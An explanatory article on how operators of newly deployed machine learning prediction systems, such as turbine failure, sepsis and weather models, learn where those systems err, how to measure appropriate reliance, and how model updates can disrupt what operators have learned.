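# How Human Operators Understand and Correct Errors from Newly Deployed AI Prediction Systems

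## What is early deployment, and what is the operator's task?

Hospitals, power companies, weather services and public agencies now give their staff predictions from machine learning software, which learns patterns from past data. The software may predict that a patient will get worse or that a gearbox will fail, and a member of staff decides what to do. These organisations expect staff to notice when the software is wrong. This is hardest in the first weeks and months of use, when nobody at the site knows what kinds of mistake the software makes there.

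Brake pads on wind turbines sometimes wear out early. Technicians can prevent a failure by climbing the turbine to inspect and repair the pad, but the climb is expensive and potentially dangerous. *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang et al., 2023) describes a model, still in preparation at the time, that uses about 1,400 inputs, including component temperatures and vibration readings, to classify a brake pad as likely or unlikely to fail within a set period. A monitoring team turns the model's output into a short summary, for instance that the pad on turbine 50 will probably fail and that its brake caliper has been heating up. An operations team uses the summary to decide what to do.

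Suppose that such a model went live last week. The operations engineer has almost no earlier warnings to compare with this one. Turbines fail only about once a month across the whole project, so the first week probably did not include a failure. A false warning could send a crew on a risky climb for nothing, but the turbine may stand idle if the engineer ignores a true one. The engineer has to use the summary, the readings and a general knowledge of turbines to decide whether to send a crew.

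### Prediction systems, operators and early deployment

A prediction system is software that learns from data and gives a person a score, class, forecast or recommendation about a case. The operator is the person who receives the prediction at work and decides what to do, such as a clinician, a plant operator, a child welfare call screener or a weather forecaster. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, describe the usual division of labour, in which the software gathers the information and turns it into a judgement or a proposed action, while the human acts mainly as a "safety checkpoint" with the final say. They add that someone who took no part in gathering or weighing the information often has little awareness of the situation, which makes the output hard to check.

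Experiments often recruit people who are not working operators, which limits how well their results apply to real workplaces. Most of the 92 participants in *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study that simulated the control room of a formaldehyde plant, were master's students in chemical engineering. Srivastava and colleagues recruited people online to play the commander of a spacecraft in Mars orbit.

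Early deployment is the period from a system's first live use until the people working with it know its local error pattern, meaning which kinds of case it gets wrong at that site and how often. The period has no fixed length and can last more than a year where the predicted event is rare. *A Scalable Predictive Maintenance Model for Detecting Wind Turbine Component Failures* (Gigoni, Betti and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that monitors gearboxes and bearings in 150 turbines at six wind farms in Italy and Romania. The team tuned it on faults from 2015 and 2016 and ran it live through 2017, when it produced 25 warnings. Plant operators replied about almost half of these, and more than 90% of the warnings they replied about were true. This is a good result, although the team included staff of the system's vendor and the paper gives no outcome for the warnings that drew no reply. It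 also means that a full year of live use produced at most one confirmed false alarm, which gave operators very little evidence of what the system's false alarms look like.

A system can become new to its operators again when it is updated or moved. An update may change which cases it gets wrong, so that experience with the old version misleads. Moving it to another hospital or plant can have the same effect even if the software is unchanged, because the data at the new site may differ from the training data (distribution shift). Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, a consensus document known as DECIDE-AI, warn that even small shifts can alter clinical performance significantly and expose patients to unexpected harm. They therefore ask researchers to state which version of a system they tested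 and when each change was made. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, recommends documenting accuracy in the local population rather than relying on the figures in the validation paper. The number of warnings also varied between the wind farms. One farm with 35 turbines accounted for ten of the 25 warnings, all of them about gearboxes, while another farm with 35 turbines from a different manufacturer accounted for four.

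Developers usually introduce a system in steps. They first test it on past data and then run a silent trial, in which the system receives live data but operators do not see its predictions. After that, a small group of operators acts on the predictions in a pilot, before wider live use begins. In medicine, Vasey and colleagues place a large comparative study between the early live stage and routine monitoring. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review, explains why no step can replace the next. A silent trial can show whether the inputs arrive reliably and whether the number of alerts is manageable, but only a study in which staff see the output can show whether it changes what they do. For the operator, then, early deployment starts with the pilot.

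### Trust and reliance, overrides and corrections

Trust is an attitude, the operator's expectation that the system will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, measured by whether the operator's decisions follow the predictions. Many studies have used the two words interchangeably. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) argues that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. An engineer with ten other alerts waiting may act on a warning she doubts. Another may trust the system and still check the readings before sending a crew up a tower. The DECIDE-AI expert group left trust off its checklist because it found no commonly accepted way to measure trust in clinical AI. The group did include users' agreement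 with the system's recommendations, which an observer can count.

An override is an operator's decision to depart from the prediction in one case. It leaves the model unchanged, so the same inputs will normally produce the same wrong prediction again. A model correction changes the model, its inputs or its stored examples, and so affects later predictions. If a faulty temperature sensor sets off a false warning about turbine 50, an engineer who declines to send a crew has overridden the prediction, while one who removes that sensor's readings from the model's inputs has made a model correction. DECIDE-AI also has separate checklist items for changes to the system during a study and for when and why users departed from the system's recommendations.

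An operator can override a prediction on the spot, but a correction usually needs a developer, and operators and developers may not share a working vocabulary. Zytek and colleagues found that organisations were beginning to employ "bridges", people who understand both the model and the domain. In the turbine project, the monitoring team filled this role. A substantial correction is also an update to the model, so it can start a new period of early deployment.

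### The four outcomes

In each case, the prediction is either correct or wrong, and the operator either follows it or overrides it. For a task with only two answers, such as "will fail" and "will not fail", this gives four possible outcomes.

| | Operator follows | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction correct** | Right decision | Wrong decision (underreliance) |
| **Prediction wrong** | Wrong decision (overreliance) | Right decision |

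Appropriate reliance means following the correct predictions and overriding the wrong ones. How often operators agree with the system cannot measure it. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a system that is right in seven of ten cases. An operator who overrides three predictions may finish with four, six, eight or ten correct decisions, depending on which three they override. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, raises the same objection to agreement rates. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes from three experiments that evaluators should look at responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately.

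Live projects do not always achieve this. Zytek and colleagues considered counting brake pad failures against inspections, but failures were so rare that a trial of practical length might not have enough statistical power. They saw more promise in tracking the share of alerts that the operations team investigates further. This share is practical to collect, but it measures reliance and does not show whether the engineers are picking out the true warnings.

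Published rates of overreliance also come from two kinds of experiment. In some, participants see the prediction from the start and every case counts. In others, they answer alone, then see the prediction and may revise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the second design and counts only cases in which the initial answer and the prediction differ, since initial agreement is no sign of reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does the same, and defines overreliance as the share of disagreements with a wrong prediction in which the person switches to the AI's answer. A rate of 30% can therefore mean that people followed 30% of all wrong predictions, or that they switched in 30% of the cases where they had first disagreed with a wrong prediction. As Schoeffer and colleagues note, people in many real workplaces make no separate decision before they see the prediction. The first kind of experiment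 is therefore closer to most jobs, but the second better isolates the influence of the prediction.

### When overriding improves on the system

In a yes/no task, every override of a wrong prediction gains one correct decision and every override of a correct prediction loses one. The operator's final accuracy therefore differs from the system's own accuracy by the share of cases gained minus the share lost, a result that follows directly from the accounting in Schoeffer and colleagues. If *a* is the share of predictions that are correct, the operator improves on the AI alone only if

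(override rate on wrong predictions) × (1 − *a*) > (override rate on correct predictions) × *a*

A system with accuracy *a* = 85% makes 850 correct predictions and 150 wrong ones in 1,000 cases. An operator who overrides 40% of the wrong predictions corrects 60 errors. If the operator also overrides 5% of the correct predictions, that introduces 42.5 errors on average, and final accuracy is 86.75%, slightly better than the system alone. If the operator instead overrides 10% of the correct predictions, that introduces 85 errors, and accuracy falls to 82.5%. The operator catches the same number of errors in both scenarios, so the difference comes entirely from how often correct predictions look wrong to them. At this catch rate, the operator improves on the system only by overriding fewer than about 7% of its correct predictions.

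The condition becomes harder to meet as systems improve. At 70% accuracy, the operator has to override wrong predictions at more than 2.3 times the rate for correct ones. The ratio rises to 5.7 at 85% accuracy and 19 at 95%. Schoeffer and colleagues also derive a limit on the total number of overrides. At 85% accuracy, an operator who follows fewer than 70% of the predictions cannot match the system, however good their judgement. In 1,000 cases, they would override more than 300 predictions, of which at most 150 could be wrong, so they would introduce more errors than they corrected.

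During early deployment, nobody knows *a* for the site. Suppose the system was 95% accurate in the developer's tests but is only 85% accurate at the site. An operator who overrides 40% of wrong predictions and 5% of correct ones raises accuracy there. If the system were right 95% of the time, the same habits would lower accuracy to 92.25%. A manager who trusted the test result might therefore wrongly tell this operator to override less.

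The formula assumes that overriding a wrong prediction produces a right decision, which holds only when there are two possible answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined questions on which a model had low confidence and showed participants the model's two candidate answers. Participants adopted the model's suggestion in 77.0% of cases when it was correct and 61.0% when it was wrong, but those who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time. In such tasks, the left side of the condition must be multiplied by the chance that the operator's own answer is right.

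Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. A system that never issued a brake pad warning would almost always be correct, but it would be useless. When one kind of error is much more serious than the other, the errors an operator corrects and introduces should be weighted by how serious they are. An operator who lowers accuracy by ordering a few extra inspections may still be doing the job well.

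### Two standards of success

Whether an operator with a prediction system has done well depends on what their performance is compared with. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) proposes two standards. The human and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the unaided human. Meeting the first standard shows that the operator's judgement adds something to the predictions. Meeting the second shows that the system has not made decisions worse than they were before it was introduced.

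An operator using an AI system can outperform the AI alone but do worse than they would have unaided, or the reverse. The operator who scores 86.75% with an 85% system has beaten the AI alone, but the system has done harm if the same person would have scored 90% without it. The operator who scores 82.5% has failed to beat the AI, but has still done 7.5 points better with the system if their unaided score was 75%.

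Schlicker and colleagues observed both kinds of failure in one experiment. Their 48 participants, practising physicians and final-year medical students, classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to zero. In the first block of ten sounds, participants had one wrong recommendation to catch and nine correct ones to accept. They averaged 81.45% accuracy, below the AI's 90%. In the three later blocks, they did better than the failing AI but worse than the unaided baseline, measured in the half of the group who answered before seeing each recommendation.

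Outside a laboratory, that baseline is often missing. DECIDE-AI treats a comparison group as optional in early clinical studies, on the grounds that these are usually too small to establish efficacy and that earlier data on unassisted care can often serve as the comparison. That works only where such data exist. If a plant or hospital did not record how its staff performed before it switched a system on, it will find it hard to say later whether their decisions have got worse.

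## Why are a new system's predictions hard to interpret?

To decide which predictions to override, an operator needs some idea of what a prediction means at their own site, such as how often a warning there turns out to be true. Several things make this hard to know in the first months, and most of them would be a problem even for an operator who understood perfectly how the model works.

### The site differs from the training data

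A risk score reflects how often an event followed similar inputs in the model's training data. When a new site has different patients, equipment or record-keeping, the same inputs can indicate a different risk. The displayed score looks the same whether or not this distribution shift has occurred.

One well-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 a University of Michigan team published what it described as the first independent validation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The team examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's health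 system, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly given antibiotics.

Such models are commonly measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the Michigan team found a value of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

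Distribution shift probably explains only part of this gap. Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that the model also used information clinicians record once they already suspect sepsis, so a test that includes those late predictions makes the model look better than it is. The site still mattered, since the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across external validations.

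Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can fit to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems just after each had switched to it. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old version, which ran unseen on the same patients, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations were using the new version in August 2025 and that more than 100 still used the original.

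Local fitting improved the model, but the same score still meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the alert threshold at 14 in Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Georgia. A score of 30 would therefore trigger an alert in Michigan but not at Emory, and a nurse who moved from one to the other would have to relearn how to read the scores.

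### Wrong inputs produce ordinary-looking scores

A model calculates its prediction from a list of numbers and, unless its developers build in a check, still produces one when a sensor is stuck, a unit has changed or a field is empty. Data software often fills an empty field with a typical value, which makes the case look normal. The brake pad model described earlier has far too many inputs for an engineer to check by eye. At a US child welfare agency, a technical fault once gave call screeners miscalculated risk scores that looked no different from correct ones.

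In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put a machine learning model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into operation alongside its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). ECMWF (2025) explains that both models start from the same estimate of current conditions. A new version of the IFS changed the soil moisture values in that estimate. AIFS had learned a false link between soil moisture and rain during training, so it began to forecast rain in places far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) calls this fault "Rain Pox".

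The false rain usually came to 1 or 2 mm a day, an unremarkable amount in most places. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* says that it always seemed to appear at the same points, including one in the English Fens, but not in every forecast. A forecaster could catch it on a day of high pressure and clear sky, but it was much harder to see on a wet day, when the model seemed to add it to the real rain. ECMWF cut the weight on soil moisture by a factor of 100 and retrained the model. ECMWF (2025) dates the repaired version to 31 July, five months after launch.

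ECMWF caught a similar problem before it reached users. The first version of AIFS ENS, which produces a range of possible forecasts instead of one, performed worse when it started from the data of the next IFS version. ECMWF's *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2* gives this as the reason for upgrading both models on the same day in May 2026. ECMWF could test the two systems together in advance because it runs both. A hospital that buys its prediction system from one company and its laboratory software from another may hear of a change only after it has happened.

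Missing data can have the same effect as wrong data. According to Wong and colleagues, the new Epic model cannot predict accurately in a patient's first hour of care without a complete blood count. The model still produces a score between 0 and 100 when the blood count is missing. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and discarded those early scores, which excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

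### Most warnings of a rare event are false

Suppose that 2% of patients on a ward will develop a condition. A system detects 80% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent for 90% of the others (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients, 20 will develop the condition and 16 of them set off an alarm. Of the 980 others, 10% set off an alarm as well, which makes 98 false alarms. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are true. In general,

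share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

which here is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098) ≈ 0.14. The 2021 figures for the Epic model follow the same pattern. With 33% sensitivity, 83% specificity and sepsis in 6.6% of hospitalisations, the formula gives 12%, which matches the share of alerts that the Michigan team found to be true.

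An operator who meets six false alarms for every true one may conclude that the system is broken, although it is performing as specified. At that rate, the chance that the first ten alarms will all be false is 22% (0.86 to the tenth power). A model that is better at telling patients with sepsis from those without it can still have a smaller share of true alarms. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the Epic model did this best at MetroHealth, with an AUROC of 0.92, but only 20% of the patients it flagged there had sepsis. In Oregon the AUROC was 0.85 and the share was 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common.

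The share also depends on whether one counts patients or alerts, so a manager and a nurse may quote different figures and both be right. Between 13% and 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis at some point in their stay. But the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

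### The first weeks contain too few cases

Take again a system advertised as 95% accurate that is only 85% accurate at the new site. An operator follows the first 20 cases and learns the outcome of each. If *a* is the accuracy and errors occur independently, the chance of seeing no error is *a*²⁰ and the chance of seeing exactly one is 20 × (1 − *a*) × *a*¹⁹. For *a* = 0.85,

0.85²⁰ + 20 × 0.15 × 0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.039 + 0.137 ≈ 0.18

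So the operator has about an 18% chance of seeing at most one error, which would seem to confirm the advertised figure. A system that is 95% accurate would produce such a record 74% of the time, so the record supports the supplier's claim, but only by a factor of about four. Even 20 correct predictions in a row would not rule out a high error rate, since a system that errs in 14% of cases has about a 5% chance of producing them.

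Bad luck can also make a good system look unreliable. A system that is 95% accurate has about an 8% chance of making three or more errors in its first 20 cases, and an 85% accurate system makes three on average. In a large department, a few operators will probably see a good system do this badly. If ten operators pool their records, they can tell the two systems apart much more easily, because in 200 cases they would expect about 30 errors at 85% accuracy and 10 at 95%.

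Real errors often cluster in one kind of patient or machine, so an operator may learn nothing about that kind from the first 20 cases. The problem is worse when the event being predicted is rare. If 2% of cases are positive, there is a 67% chance that the first 20 include no positives, in which case the operator cannot have seen the system miss one.

### Outcomes arrive late, or never

The calculation above assumes that the operator finds out what happened each time. A call screener at a child welfare agency may wait months to learn whether a child came to harm, and by then has dealt with many other calls. Some outcomes never reach the person who saw the prediction. A ward nurse may not hear about a patient who got worse after moving to another ward. In the gearbox project described earlier, plant operators replied to only about half of the warnings.

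Acting on a warning can also remove the evidence that it was correct. If a technician replaces a worn brake pad in time, the pad never fails, and unless someone writes down how worn it was, the record looks the same as after a false alarm. In the ward example, 16 of 114 alarms were true. If prompt treatment prevents the condition in eight of those 16 patients, the condition follows only 7% of alarms instead of 14%, and someone who looks only at outcomes could wrongly conclude that the model is failing. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that the observed link between predictions and outcomes may weaken in this way even when the system is helping patients.

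Clinicians' responses to alerts can also make a system look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a body fluid culture and antibiotics, and there were signs of organ dysfunction. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition and the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They think the effect was limited, because sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched to the new version, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. Their definition also left out anyone with sepsis who never received treatment, so the figures would not include a case that both the model and the doctors missed.

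Weather forecasters get faster feedback than most operators, but they can lose it during severe storms, when they need it most. When Storm Amy hit north-western Europe in October 2025, its winds disabled the weather station on the Scottish island of Tiree. *Severe storms in the age of machine learning* (Karmouche, Hewson and Magnusson, 2026) compared forecasts of the storm's winds with station measurements and concluded that the measured peaks were very likely too low, partly because of this outage.

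### Useful predictions come before the evidence

An early warning system is most valuable when it detects a problem before the operator does, but at that point the operator has little to check its prediction against. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) studied this problem by interviewing 20 physicians and nurses at a 285-bed hospital in the north-eastern United States. All of them used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which uses machine learning to detect sepsis.

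The physicians thought it was very important to examine the patient before accepting an alert. One emergency physician said the system "can't help you with what it can't see", meaning the cues a doctor picks up at the bedside. Treatment guidelines also depend on specific symptoms. A prediction that comes before the symptoms gives the doctor nothing to confirm and no guideline to apply, and Henry and colleagues warn that clinicians may reject it and trust the system less. After early feedback from staff, the developers set TREWS to withhold alerts at this hospital until the patient's record contained a sign of organ dysfunction.

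The interviewers also asked what would persuade clinicians to act before symptoms appeared. Some wanted evidence from clinical trials. Others said they would need to see cases in which someone dismissed an alert and the patient later turned out to have sepsis. Clinicians gain that experience slowly, and patients may suffer in the meantime.

Most of the clinicians could not explain how TREWS differed from the rule-based alert it had replaced, and some wrongly believed it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. They did not think knowing its logic in a particular case would change their decisions. They had formed a mental model by watching how it behaved with different kinds of patient and by listening to colleagues, which is experience a new user lacks. TREWS had been running for at least six months when the interviews began, so the interviews reflect how people saw a system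 they were used to. The interviews also come from a single hospital where staff had been unusually receptive to the system, and the researchers' affiliations include a company, Bayesian Health.

Holding back an alert until there is visible evidence makes it easier to check but gives up some of the warning time. Wong and colleagues report that the new Epic model's correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. The original Epic model had the opposite weakness, since an alert that comes after the doctor already suspects sepsis is easy to confirm but adds little.

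### Plausible forecasts can have unfamiliar biases

Some wrong predictions look right because the predictions around them are mostly right. Storm Éowyn struck Ireland on 24 January 2025, a month before AIFS became operational, and set a national record for mean wind speed on land of 39.4 metres per second (m/s). *Forecasts for Storm Éowyn* (Magnusson, Duffy and Creagh) compares forecasts from ECMWF's two models 30 hours ahead. The "analysis" in the table is ECMWF's best estimate of the actual weather.

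| | Lowest pressure | Strongest mean wind |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 941 hPa | 38 m/s |
| IFS (physics-based) | 940 hPa | 44 m/s |
| AIFS (machine learning) | 935 hPa | 30 m/s |

Both models put the storm in the right place. *Machine Learning in NWP* (Magnusson, 2025) reports that in forecasts made two days ahead, AIFS located the strongest winds better than the IFS did but again made them much weaker, at 33 m/s against 46 m/s. In the 30-hour forecast, the IFS overshot the analysis by 6 m/s. The analysis is itself uncertain because none of the available buoys were near the strongest winds.

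The AIFS forecast is easy to misread because its pressure and wind predictions do not fit together in the usual way. Storms with very low central pressure generally have very strong winds. AIFS predicted a lower central pressure than the IFS did, but its strongest wind was just below hurricane force (about 33 m/s). A forecaster who checked the storm's position and pressure would have had good reason to believe the wind speed too.

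The bias arises partly because ECMWF penalised the square of each error when training the model. Suppose a narrow band of 40 m/s wind is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and the other will get 20 m/s. A forecast that picks one town is perfect half the time and wrong by 20 m/s in both towns the other half. Its penalty is then 400 + 400 = 800, so its average penalty is 400. A forecast of 30 m/s for both towns is always wrong by 10 m/s in each, for a penalty of 100 + 100 = 200. Training therefore favours the moderate forecast, although neither town will get that wind. AIFS also uses a grid of roughly 30 km, compared with 9 km for the IFS, and the 30 km grid is too coarse to capture the narrowest bands of wind.

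In *what you need to be aware of when using ECMWF's ML models*, a training session for forecasters, Plumridge and Haiden (2025) pointed out that forecasting winds slightly too low helps to reduce the average error. The usual accuracy figures therefore don't reveal this fault and can even improve because of it. AIFS, ECMWF's machine-learning model, can have a lower average error than the older model and still forecast a dangerous storm less accurately.

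The weakness has lasted beyond the first version. Karmouche and colleagues found the same pattern in Storm Amy, where the model forecast the track and pressure reasonably well but made the peak winds too weak. AIFS ENS, which ECMWF trains differently, came closer but also underestimated the peak winds. ECMWF revised its lists of known issues when it released version 2 of both models in May 2026, according to its *Blog from May, 2026* (2026). The list for the single-forecast model still includes winds that are too weak around cyclones, along with overly smooth maps, occasional rain without cloud and too few completely clear or overcast skies.

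With a published list of this kind, forecasters don't have to discover each fault themselves, but they still have to apply the list to each map they read. During Storm Éowyn, a few of the IFS's many parallel forecasts showed extreme winds, the strongest above 50 m/s. Ireland's weather service, Met Éireann, told ECMWF that its forecasters would generally discount such values as outliers. With AIFS, forecasters have to do the opposite and raise the predicted wind speeds, even though nothing on the map looks wrong.

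## How do operators learn where the system errs, and what does an update do to that knowledge?

Most operators have no published list of faults like ECMWF's, so they work out where a new system goes wrong from the errors they happen to see. An engineer who has had three false brake pad warnings, all on cold mornings, may start to distrust any warning on a cold morning. This rule may be correct, too broad or too narrow, and even if it is correct, an update to the model can suddenly make it wrong.

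### From single errors to a rule

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) define a system's error boundary as the true rule that separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. The operator's mental model includes a guess at this boundary, which may be based on different information from what the system uses. For instance, a doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking a medicine, while the system has only the health record.

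The researchers used CAJA, an online game set on an assembly line, to watch people form such a guess. An AI called Marvin labels each object as defective or not, and the player either accepts the label or presses a "compute" button that always gives the right answer. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. Accepting therefore pays, on average, only for kinds of object that Marvin gets right more than 80% of the time. The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

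One player's record shows how uneven this learning can be. Marvin mislabelled every small circle and nothing else. After accepting a wrong label on a small red circle, the player began to override Marvin on those. She then lost money on several small blue circles before she learned to override those too. Later she made a mistake on another small red circle, and she began to treat all small circles alike only after that. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

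Her early rule was too narrow because it included colour, when only size and shape mattered. Distrusting every small object would have been too broad, and a player who did so would have given up 4 cents on each small square that Marvin labelled correctly.

### Simple and consistent faults are easier to learn

Bansal and colleagues then varied the error boundary and compared players' earnings. They hired 25 workers for each condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not playing seriously. This may also have removed people who tried to learn the rule and failed, so the remaining scores probably overstate how well the average player did.

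Players earned less when Marvin failed on two combinations of features, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on only one, such as red squares. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. In both cases, this was because there were more possible rules for when Marvin failed. If each feature has two values, three features allow 12 two-feature combinations and five allow 40. If Marvin fails on two of the 12 combinations, there are 66 possible pairs.

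The researchers also made Marvin's errors less consistent. In some conditions, Marvin mislabelled only 85% or 70% of the objects covered by the rule but still made no errors elsewhere. Players found these boundaries harder to learn, although the share who chose the best action rose over time. In another condition, Marvin mislabelled 85% of the objects covered by the rule and 15% of all the others. The share who chose the best action stayed close to 50% and barely improved.

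The payoffs may explain part of that last result. When Marvin is right on 85% of the objects outside the rule, accepting its label there earns an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it never errs there. Players therefore had much less to gain from learning the rule, and the random errors also made it harder to detect. Still, this condition is probably the closest to real work, where a system has weak spots but also makes occasional errors elsewhere. Some newer AI models can also answer the same question differently each time they run, such as those studied in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026).

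An operator who knows when a system errs can sometimes change the conditions so that it works, rather than just override it. In a combat game described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), researchers planted failures in the AI, such as making it stop attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. Players who understood this could lure enemies out of that corner and keep using the AI. Similarly, a nurse who knows that the Epic sepsis model is inaccurate without a blood count could get the count before relying on the score. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may therefore be a better partner than a more capable but unpredictable one.

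### How a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions

In a second paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), the same team considers what happens when an update changes where the system errs. They imagine a doctor who has worked for a year with a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy and has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. The doctor does not know about the new errors, so she may make wrong decisions about these patients because she has stopped checking the model's predictions for them.

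The team tested this in CAJA over 150 rounds. Marvin was 80% accurate at first and 85% accurate after an update at round 75. For one group of players, Marvin's errors still followed the same rule. A second group received a compatible update, which narrowed the errors without adding any, for example from blue squares to small blue squares. A third group received an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin previously labelled correctly. The compatible update raised players' performance, but the incompatible one lowered it below that of players who received no update and so had a less accurate Marvin.

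An example with 100 cases shows how this can happen. Suppose that the old model is right on 80 cases, the new one on 85, and both on 70. An operator has learned the old boundary perfectly, so she accepts the 80 predictions that used to be right and computes the other 20. With CAJA's payoffs, she earned $3.20 per 100 cases before the update. If she keeps the same habits afterwards, she earns only $1.20:

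| Old model | New model | Cases | Operator's habit | Earnings after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | Accept | +$2.80 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Accept | −$1.60 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | Compute | $0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Compute | $0 |

The new model corrects 15 old errors, but the operator gains nothing because she still overrides those predictions. The 10 new errors all fall where she had learned to trust the system. If she learned exactly where the new model errs, she would earn $3.40, only 20 cents more than before the update.

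The same arithmetic suggests that the experiment was bound to make incompatible updates look bad. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the extra accuracy was worth at most about 15 cents to a player who already knew the old boundary, while accepting one wrong label cost 16 cents. With a longer game or a smaller penalty, players might have recovered their losses. The workshop paper presents the result as a graph, without the number of players in each group or a statistical test, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

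Long experience can make relearning slower. Suppose the doctor has seen the old model get 20 out of 20 elderly patients right, and adds each outcome from the updated model to that record. She would need to see six errors in a row before her estimate of the model's accuracy on these patients fell below 80%. Telling her about the update would give her a reason to discard the old record, but she still wouldn't know where the new errors are.

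### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what operators have learned by asking what share of the cases that the old model got right the new one also gets right:

compatibility score = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

In the example above, this is 70/80 = 87.5%. An update that adds no errors scores 100%.

A score of 87.5% is close to what chance would produce. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the new model would be right on about 85% of the cases the old model got right, giving a score of about 85%. The score could not be lower than about 81%, because the old model is right on 80 cases out of 100 and the new model on 85, so both must be right on at least 65 of the same cases. A developer should therefore compare the score with the new model's accuracy as well as with 100%.

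To see how compatible ordinary updates are, the researchers trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, and averaged the scores over 500 runs. They did this for three prediction tasks, using logistic regression (a simple statistical model) and a small neural network.

| Prediction | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 72% | 53% |
| Loan default | 66% | 63% |
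| Death in hospital | 40% | 76% |

The second model ranked cases better in every comparison. For deaths in hospital, the logistic regression's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, yet the new model was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Most routine updates would involve a much smaller increase than from 200 to 5,000 training examples. These compatibility scores may therefore be lower than a hospital or bank would usually see, but they do show that higher accuracy does not guarantee compatibility.

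### Training a model to avoid new errors

Ordinary training gives a model a penalty on each example, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the right answer. This penalty takes no account of what the previous version did. The team's longer paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), proposes an additional penalty for new errors. In the form given in the workshop paper, the model minimises

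ordinary penalty + λ × (ordinary penalty on examples the old model got right)

The developer chooses λ. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and at λ = 1 the examples that the old model got right count twice.

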